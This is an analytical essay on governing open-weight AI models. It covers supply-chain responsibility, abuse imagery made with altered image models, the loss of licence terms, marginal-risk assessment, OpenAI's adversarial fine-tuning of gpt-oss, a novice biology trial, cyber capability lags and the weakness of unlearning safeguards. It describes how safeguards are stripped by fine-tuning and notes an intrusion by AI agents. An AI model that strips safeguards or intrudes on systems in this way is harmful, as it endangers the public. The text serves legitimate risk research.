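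**The deployer**, such as the company behind a medical transcription tool, is the only one in the chain who sees how real users behave. It can filter requests and answers, close accounts and keep a person in charge of risky decisions. But it can't easily tell whether somebody further up the chain has planted a hidden fault. It also has to choose and install its own filters, and François and colleagues found that the available tools duplicated one another and often didn't work together. They say that where rules are unsettled, companies often take these precautions mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weak incentive when the victims aren't customers and never learn which product harmed them. And somebody who runs a model at home is their own deployer, so nobody else checks how they use it.

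**Independent researchers** can examine the internals of an open model in ways that the owner of a closed model would not allow, and can warn everyone about the faults they find. However, they cannot make anyone fix those faults or see how people use the model. They also have little incentive to do tedious work, such as repeating old tests on each new derivative model, because it brings neither grants nor recognition. Some useful tests also carry legal risks.

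**The regulator** can compel the others to act, at least within its own borders. It sees only what they report and what it tests itself. Tse and colleagues cite a March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI by NIST, the American standards agency, to support the point that nobody can observe a model from a central place after people download it. Regulators also tend to neglect risks to people abroad when domestic companies would bear the cost of a rule.

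The American and Chinese governments have recently leaned toward different approaches to open-weight models. In August, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticized Washington's voluntary safety review because it apparently left out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicts that China will let companies release basic models freely, but will review the strongest ones and keep the most sensitive inside the country.

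### Calabresi's principle

The best-known rule for deciding which of these actors gets which duty comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, regardless of who is morally to blame. If a railway can prevent a collision with a £1,000 signal and the farmer next door would need a £10,000 fence to do the same, the railway should pay for collisions, and it will then buy the signal.

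Varian found that such a rule works badly when every party has to act, and in the AI supply chain one actor's precautions are often nearly useless without another's. Suppose altered models cause harm of 100 a year. A hosting platform could spend 20 searching its site for them, but this would prevent only 30 of the harm, because many uploaders don't say what their models are or where they came from. Fine-tuners could label their uploads for a total of 5. The labels alone would prevent no harm, but a platform that had them could prevent 90.

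| | Cost | Harm prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform searches | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Fine-tuners label | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Both | 25 | 90 | 65 |

Assigning responsibility requires comparing combinations of measures, because the cheapest combination may involve several actors. Someone who judged each actor separately would put the whole duty on the platform, dismiss labelling as a waste of money, and lose most of the gain.

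The law need not pursue every fine-tuner to get models labelled. If the platform had to pay for whatever harm remained, its yearly costs would be 90 without labels (20 for searching and 70 for harm) and 30 with them (20 for searching and 10 for harm). It would therefore spend up to 60 a year to get the labels. It can't bargain with thousands of anonymous uploaders, but it can refuse models that arrive without a label. So it may make sense to place a duty on an actor because it can make others act, even if the others do the cheapest part of the work.

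Dishonest uploaders can still write false labels or move to a laxer site. A platform that must pay for all the harm but receives only a little of the benefit will remove too much, because it loses almost nothing by deleting a useful research model that has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm. Requiring the platform to take specified reasonable steps would give it less reason to remove useful models than making it pay for all the harm.

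### Abuse imagery made with altered image models

Sexual imagery of children is an example of harm that is already happening along the supply chain. Open-weight image models can produce realistic pictures from a written description, and some people have altered them to produce this imagery. Casper and colleagues write that altered open models have become the most common tools for making it, citing a 2025 study by Hawkins and colleagues and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed.

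The first chance to prevent this comes before anyone trains a model. Image models learn from enormous collections of pictures gathered from the web, which may include photographs of real abuse. The people who assemble a collection can check each picture against a list of hashes, short codes calculated from known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the images themselves. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is one such system, but its users need Microsoft's permission, and François and colleagues report that groups assembling open collections regularly lack the tools and expertise for the job. Hashes also identify only pictures that somebody has already found.

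The developer can run the same checks again and report what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Even a dataset with no abuse images can teach a model what children and adult pornography look like, and a user may then combine the two. Srikumar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content in the training data. A developer can go further by leaving out sexual content altogether, though somebody may add it back by fine-tuning.

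Developers have often pointed to their licences. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reports that when American officials asked in 2024 about risks from open weights, Stability AI, which publishes image models, answered that its most capable ones came with licences forbidding a range of unlawful uses. A licence adds very little protection against this crime, because someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract.

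Hosting platforms can remove models that people have adapted to produce child abuse imagery. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, keeps a list of hashes of known models of this kind, so that platforms can recognise them when someone uploads them. But an ordinary file hash changes if the file changes at all, so a slightly retrained copy would not match. Platforms then depend on tests, model descriptions and user reports, and François and colleagues found no open test of how safe a model is in this respect.

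Deployers, such as websites that generate pictures, can filter requests and check the results. The hash lists used to screen training data are of little use here, because every generated picture is new. Social media companies face the same difficulty when they try to stop the pictures from spreading.

Possessing or sharing these images is a crime in many countries, so police can act against someone who has them without proving which model made them or who altered the model, an advantage they lack with most misuse of AI. But police usually get involved after the images exist, and they rely heavily on reports from companies, which have nothing to report if someone generates images at home and shows them to nobody.

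Calabresi's question has more than one answer in this case. The dataset maker can most cheaply keep out known photographs, and the platform can most cheaply stop an altered model from reaching thousands of people. Neither can do the other's job, and a failure early in the chain makes every later job harder.

### Legal protection for researchers

The law is one reason there is no open test. A researcher might have to create abuse imagery to check whether a model can make it, and needs examples of it to check whether a filter works. Creating or possessing this material may be a crime. According to François and colleagues, possession laws and the lack of a clear safe harbour for researchers make it difficult to share the data needed for safety work.

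Less extreme tests raise a milder version of the problem. If a court read it literally, a use policy that bans writing malicious software would also ban a researcher from testing whether the model will write it. The developer of an open model can't cut off researchers' access, as the developer of a closed model can, but it could still threaten to sue them. A university's lawyers may advise against a project for that reason alone.

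Only the researcher bears the legal risk of a good test, although everyone shares its benefits. A safe harbour would remove part of that risk without public spending.

A broad exemption would be dangerous, however, because criminals would call themselves researchers and every extra copy of a real photograph harms the child in it again. Legislators could give ordinary testing fairly broad protection, provided researchers act in good faith, report faults privately and don't publish working attacks. For abuse imagery, they could authorise a few secure institutions to hold the material, test developers' models on it and give the developers only the results. Thorn already takes similar care, requiring approval before anyone can use its collection of prompts known to produce such images.

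### Hosting platforms as a point of oversight

Tse and colleagues call hosting platforms the place "where oversight actually happens". There are millions of models but only a few large sites for sharing them, including Hugging Face and ModelScope, so a rule those sites enforce reaches far more models than a regulator could examine individually. The UK AI Security Institute similarly thinks tools for tracing a model's origins will remain little used until the platforms build them in.

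A platform can inspect models before listing them or act only when it receives complaints. Srikumar and colleagues see two problems with inspection. Open developers often upload unfinished versions and improve them in public, which is impractical if each version must wait for approval. Inspecting every model in advance might also turn the platform from a neutral host into a publisher, with more responsibility for what it carries. A reasonable compromise would be to inspect only the most capable models and those that quickly become popular, and to rely on complaints for the rest.

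Platforms can also misuse this power or give in to pressure. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Its staff publicly cited a clause in the underlying project's licence. Hugging Face at first blacked out the record of the removal request. After journalists reported on a draft of the study, it restored part of the record and stated that the rightsholder had made the request. The removals may have been proper under the licence, but outsiders could not judge that at the time. If governments want platforms to remove more models, they should also require platforms to publish their reasons and hear appeals.

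### How use restrictions get lost

People further down the chain can meet many of their duties only if they know what those duties are. Some developers attach conditions to a model, such as a ban on using it for surveillance. The weights don't contain these conditions, so each successive fine-tuner has to copy them into the description of any derivative.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified which models were based on others. They found 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions, then traced 133,812 descendants through up to ten steps of copying and alteration.

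The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. Starting from 100%, that rate leaves about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Losses were heavy in every major model family, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied to a descendant. At seven steps, this was possible for only 9% of descendants. They call this limit the "governance horizon", the first distance at which the share drops below 20%. For many derivatives, though, the terms can't be determined from public records much sooner than the name suggests. The share was only 38% after one step and about half for the next three.

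Ordinary software does better at preserving licences. Python packages list the other packages they need in a computer-readable form. When Xu and colleagues followed packages under a strict licence called the GPL, the average strictness of the licences fell by more than half within two steps along the supply chain, then levelled off. The comparison is loose because they measured how strict the licences were, while the main study measured whether anyone could find them. Still, the result suggests that openness alone doesn't cause licences to be lost.

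They then simulated some rules that a platform could impose. Under one rule, a model with no stated terms takes on its ancestors' terms. This did not extend the horizon until the platform applied it to at least half of the unlabelled models, because many of them have no ancestor with clear terms to pass on. Another rule requires every model to declare its terms, and treats a model as restricted if none of its ancestors had terms. This raised the average horizon from 7 steps to 8.5 when applied to half of the unlabelled models, and to almost 20 when applied to three quarters, though the last figure varied enormously between runs.

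The better result comes partly from how the rule works. A model with no known history counts as solved once the platform marks it "restricted", whether or not its maker restricted it. This default is clear but may be wrong, which would discourage honest users from using models they are free to use.

Restoring the label doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such licences rest on copyright, which may or may not cover a model's weights. It also cites an argument that a developer can't sue people who got the model from someone else. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reported that, at the end of 2024, no developer was known to have gone to court over these terms, even where misuse was plain.

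The restrictions still have some effect, because companies generally obey terms that might expose them to a lawsuit. A hospital's lawyers will respect a ban on using a model for diagnosis if they know about it. Losing the labels therefore matters most for careful users, and China's request that developers specify prohibited uses will help those users only if the list stays attached to the model through the first few rounds of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues want the terms to remain attached automatically, for instance through a platform-run registry or a signature inside the weights, but these methods are at an early stage.

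### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

One objection is that when six actors share a duty, each can easily ignore it. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge studies suggesting that responsibility can fall "through the cracks" in a complicated chain. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass between many actors in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who caused a harm. The Oxford-led group's warning about weaker accountability also applies here.

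Splitting the cost of a harm weakens each actor's reason to prevent it, and each actor added to the chain weakens it further. Suppose a harm would cost 100, and one of five actors could prevent it by spending 30. If the law splits the cost equally, that actor saves only 20 by preventing the harm, so it does nothing. It would spend the 30 if it had to pay the full 100.

Supporters can reply that they would divide the tasks without dividing liability for the harm. Each task would be assigned to one actor, who would be liable for all the harm that followed from neglecting it. The developer would answer for skipping the tests on altered copies, and the platform for leaving up a model after a credible report that it was made for abuse. In principle, this gives every actor as much reason to be careful as a single responsible owner would have.

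The existing proposals only partly do this. Srikumar and colleagues name main actors for their measures, but they list which actors are best suited to particular measures as an open question, and their recommendations are voluntary. François and colleagues put accountability outside the scope of their work. Tse and colleagues want fine-tuners, platforms and deployers to have their own safety procedures, but treat responsibility as unsettled when somebody alters a model to cause harm. People worry about this case most, and advocates of shared responsibility have not yet resolved it.

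If the person who stripped a model's safeguards is anonymous, a backstop rule could hold a platform that knowingly kept offering the copy responsible from the moment it knew. This would solve only part of the problem. When criminals pass a copy among themselves, there is no platform to hold responsible, so the developer's decisions before release and police work are almost the only protection left.

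## How much risk an open release adds

The marginal risk of an open release is how much it adds to the risk that already exists. Without it, criminals could still search the web, buy hacking tools, trick a closed model into helping or download an older open one. Supporters of free release usually think the marginal risk is small, while supporters of testing think it could be large for the strongest models. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

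### Measuring marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that security specialists use to plan for attacks on computer systems. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what money and skill.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
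3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on software that searches for security flaws. Criminals had used such tools for years, and companies could use them to find and repair flaws. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. They also doubted that a closed model's owner would reliably catch criminals using it, since a criminal and a security engineer make much the same requests. They therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

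They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 of them using older techniques. But someone with a little skill could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, then share the altered copy with people who had no skill. The owner of a closed model could block such requests. Many open image models run on a laptop or phone, so the researchers thought it was too late to restrict access to them. They recommended acting against the altered copies and the spread of the images instead.

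Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased risk, though the missing steps didn't make the analyses wrong.

How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose that, of 1,000 people attempting a harmful task, 20 would succeed with only a search engine, 30 with a closed model and its safeguards, and 50 with an open model whose safeguards they had removed. Publishing the open model then adds 30 successes compared with the search engine, 20 compared with the closed model, and none compared with an equally capable open model that is already public. People who agree on all these figures could still disagree about the marginal risk because they chose different comparisons.

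The method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Its inventors acknowledge both gaps.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Other developers had mostly reported only how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They trained copies of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology or hacking, and kept those copies private.

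The alterations made a large difference on some tests. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the altered copy scored higher than human experts. The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give beginners meaningful help creating known biological threats, and it had judged o3 below that level. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the closed model.

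In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, usually by a small margin. Its lead was clear on a new test based on laboratory procedures that experts had used and that weren't available online. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

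The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The altered copy scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker looking for flaws in public code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

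"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what open models could do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study's weaknesses bias its estimate of gpt-oss's risk in both directions. The researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. But they had limited training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also compared gpt-oss with o3 as if attackers could get past all of o3's safeguards. If those safeguards stopped even some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the scores suggest.

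OpenAI also chose the tests, ran most of them and made the decision. An outside tester could settle much of the doubt by giving every model in the comparison the same hostile training and the same tools. That would be expensive, and the test scores still wouldn't measure what a person could do with the model's help.

The study is also old for this field. Gpt-oss scores about 141 on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152, slightly more than OpenAI's closed GPT-5. A reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about the risk from open models that people can download now.

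### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

A model can answer difficult questions about biology without helping anyone do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with that work, using 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

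The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main result could easily have arisen by chance. The difference in growing cells came close to statistical significance, and reached it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

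Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had reached that step.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

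The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the low success rate observed, a trial this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was more informative about very large effects, and the combined estimate suggests that AI didn't make people three times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

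The benefit that the trial measured is an upper limit on what openness alone would have added for beginners at that time. The AI group used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, so they had roughly the help that an open model of the same ability would have given them. But the researchers compared them with people who had no AI at all, while criminals without an open model could still get some help from a closed one.

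The trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arriving in the last weeks. Strong open models have since reached a similar general level, though a general index may not measure skill in biology. One common failure was that the models suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder, but they also lacked the expertise that helps a trained biologist spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

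A more decisive trial would use current models and three groups: one with the internet, one with closed models and their normal safeguards, and one with an open model that no longer refused requests. The difference between the last two groups would be the marginal risk of openness for people like the participants. The trial would also have to be much larger. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%.

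### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are always some months behind closed ones, the strongest closed models can serve as a warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. To measure the lag, researchers find when a closed model first matched an open model's score. If an open model published in June matches a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

*Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates for general ability and hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results of hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both general ability and hacking.

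| Tester and date | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
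| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

All the estimates are below one year, the upper limit in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they don't show a common trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as widening slightly, while AISI found that the hacking gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's later figure for hacking comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

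The lag also depends on the test. Z.AI reports that its GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the hacking test ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model about four months older. This test alone suggests a shorter lag than Epoch's 6–7 months, although Z.AI and CAISI may have run it differently. According to the newsletter Interconnects AI, both CAISI and Epoch use simple, standard set-ups instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

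AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack by themselves. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. The network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could attack a well-protected company.

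An open model that is several months behind may still add risk because it is cheaper to run. AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. An attacker who can make more than 40 attempts for the price of one may succeed with a weaker model, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed.

### What defenders can do in a few months

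The Firefox web browser shows how useful a few months can be. In February 2026, according to Anthropic, its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious flaws it fixed in all of 2025. It then sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. GLM-5.2, the open model that matched Opus 4.6 on many hacking tests, came out in June. An attacker who used it to look for those 22 flaws would have found them only in copies of Firefox that people hadn't updated.

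However, some people are slow to update. To protect them, Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after releasing fixes (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

The fix itself can also help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive it. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the code for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. They report that the model turned these into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

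A lead of several months does not help with this problem, because the danger begins when the repair becomes public. Mozilla could reduce the danger by sending out repairs sooner after publishing them. The result also shows how quickly a judgement about marginal risk can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated flaw-finding as low in 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Closed models still give some defenders better tools, but an open model can now do work that could seriously harm people who update late.

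The value of the lead therefore depends on how long protection takes. Suppose open models are five months behind. A company that can find and repair its flaws in two months has time to spare. A hospital that needs a year will be exposed for seven months. If protection requires a vaccine that takes three years to develop, people will be exposed for 31 months, and the lead will have made little difference.

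### Scott Alexander's argument from the lag

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks open models' lag behind closed ones limits the danger enough that nobody should campaign for a ban now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates the lag at about six months and expects it to stay that long.

He first considers the danger of AI systems escaping human control. He argues that if the makers of closed models have solved this problem and the makers of open ones haven't, the closed models will provide six months to prepare. Even after that, the defenders will have the stronger AI. If nobody has solved the problem, closed models are dangerous too, and open models are not the main concern.

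For criminals, his argument assumes that harm will grow gradually. Before AI makes biological attacks 1,000 times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, when an attacker who would have killed one person might kill two. He expects even that to alarm the government enough to ban open models. Most terrorists have been bad at using biological weapons. On Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He also expects a wave of costly hacks to cause alarm before anything worse happens.

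Alexander gives the best objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short time models take to go from mildly to extremely dangerous. If that takes one year, and someone attempts an attack every five years on average, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, is about 82%. He replies that AI would make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. But even with one attempt a year on average, the chance of no warning would be 37%.

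His argument is stronger for hacking, because attacks happen every day and the harm from better tools should show up quickly. The argument also depends on the government acting in time. A ban after the first deaths would stop the release of stronger models, but it wouldn't remove models already on people's computers. If open models made a sudden jump like the one that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, the published weights might already be very dangerous when the first warning came. AISI says it can't predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat that jump.

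### Small additions that accumulate

Small increases in risk can add up, as the earlier example of ten releases showed, and this makes it hard to write a good rule for releases. Suppose each of five releases raises the chance of a serious attack by 3% over the one before:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 3.0% |
| Second | 3% | 6.1% |
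| Third | 3% | 9.3% |
| Fourth | 3% | 12.6% |
| Fifth | 3% | 15.9% |

Five releases that each increase the existing risk by 3% would raise it by about 16% in total (1.03⁵ − 1), because the increases multiply. After 24 such releases, the risk would have doubled. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 5% to the existing risk would permit all of them, while a rule that limited the total increase to 10% over a fixed starting point would stop the fourth.

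The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can become substantial over time. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning the total danger from a model regardless of what else is available. Otherwise, they warn, a series of open releases could reach OpenAI's High level without any single release seeming to make much difference.

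Real releases don't add risk this regularly. A new model that can do only what older ones already do may add almost nothing, and better defences can reduce the total risk even as models improve. To find out whether risk is accumulating, testers would need to run the same tests on every major open model, with its safeguards removed, and compare the results with a baseline from a fixed date instead of with the latest rival. They would also need to repeat the attacks against current defences, since a skill that was dangerous in 2025 may be harmless once companies have fixed the flaws it exploits.

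Judging each release by its marginal risk can also miss harm that developers could prevent together. Suppose a dangerous ability would cause one unit of harm a month once anyone could download it, and five developers are about to release models with this ability, one every two months. If only the first developer cancels its release, the ability becomes public two months later, so the cancellation prevents only two units of harm. Each of the other four could say that its own release adds no harm, because the ability will already be public. But if all five delayed their releases by a year, they would prevent 12 units of harm.

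Each developer could honestly report a small marginal risk while the group still causes a large harm. Marginal risk is a suitable measure of what one developer can achieve alone. Whether developers should agree on a common limit should be judged by comparing a world where they all publish with one where none of them does.

### Defenders against attackers

Stronger open models help people protect computers as well as attack them, so releasing one could even reduce the total risk. The signatories of the July 2026 letter hoped for this when they argued that defenders need models about as strong as the ones attackers have.

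Hugging Face's staff, for example, turned to the open model GLM-5.2 when a commercial model's safeguards blocked their response to the intrusion that month. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers move faster. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can.

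The case shows that safeguards meant to stop criminals can also hinder victims responding to an attack. The intruders were AI agents belonging to OpenAI, so the incident provides no evidence about what criminals could do with GLM-5.2, and it doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The commercial model's provider could have avoided the problem by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance. But small organisations may not get that approval, and a victim can't always wait for it during an attack.

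In software, attackers and defenders each have advantages. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But a defender usually knows its own systems better and can watch them for signs of an attack. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw, it can send the repair to every user at almost no cost. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", based on how well Mozilla's own team coped with finding and fixing flaws. However, Mozilla is a skilled organisation that had early access to a strong closed model, and most hospitals and small companies are in a weaker position.

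Records of real attacks could show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Researchers could first test which known flaws a new open model can exploit. If attacks on those flaws rose sharply after its release, but attacks on other flaws did not, the model would probably be helping attackers. Researchers should also measure how quickly organisations find and install repairs, because faster repairs could make up for more attacks. Measuring the model's effect would still be difficult, because companies often can't tell which model an attacker used.

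Biology may favour attackers more strongly, as Amodei fears. In his post for Anthropic, he notes that even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development, took a long time to protect the population. A software company can repair millions of computers overnight, but somebody has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to each person.

This comparison assumes the attacker has already made a weapon. The laboratory trial suggests that beginners would struggle to get that far, since about 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks with or without AI. If open models don't change this much, slow vaccines add less to the marginal risk of a release, but if they do, each additional success could do extreme harm because there would be no quick way to limit it. The same small rise in an attacker's chance of success would therefore matter more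 in biology than in most kinds of hacking.

To test Amodei's worry, researchers would need evidence about both attack and defence. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues could measure how much current models help beginners and trained biologists. Exercises with health agencies and vaccine makers could measure how quickly they would recognise an unfamiliar virus and protect people from it. Tests of a model's willingness to answer are much less informative. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

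## Whether safeguards last after release, and who pays for the research

Much of the dispute over marginal risk would end if developers could publish a model that was useful for nearly everything except serious harm and that nobody could make dangerous again. Supporters of free release would get the weights, and supporters of testing would have much less to fear. No existing safeguard comes close to this. The better ones make misuse slower or more expensive, so their value depends on how much time or money they add.

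### Filters and refusals

Filters run separately from the model, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. Some developers still publish filters with their models; Casper and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. A school can use one to protect its pupils, but a fraudster has no reason to install it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it.

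A lasting safeguard therefore has to be part of the weights and survive later changes to them. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. Researchers usually measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much fine-tuning it takes to restore a suppressed ability, counted in tokens of text or in steps. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after the computer processes a small batch of text.

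### Training a finished model to forget

Most early attempts started with a finished model. "Unlearning" methods train it further so that it can no longer give useful answers on a dangerous subject. Some versions also simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and train the model to withstand it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method and concluded that progress on the problem was achievable.

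Later tests were less encouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left that method out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They also cite two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Across the field, Casper and colleagues find that inventors often report that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the best methods, the safeguards fail within several hundred steps. These figures are closer than they look, since 500 steps with 16 examples each use 8,000 examples. The more serious weakness is that inventors train their models against a narrow range of attacks, and a safeguard that survives one kind can fail against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still puts the limit at several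 hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that unlearning is shallow because training a finished model tends to change how it behaves without changing much of what it has learned, so a little more training brings the old ability back. This can happen by accident. When they fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject, one of the leading unlearning methods quickly stopped working.

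### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. They built a filter for training data with two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on risky biology. A simple program then searched the whole training collection for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
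2. A small model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and separated the risky ones from harmless texts that happened to mention, say, pathogens.

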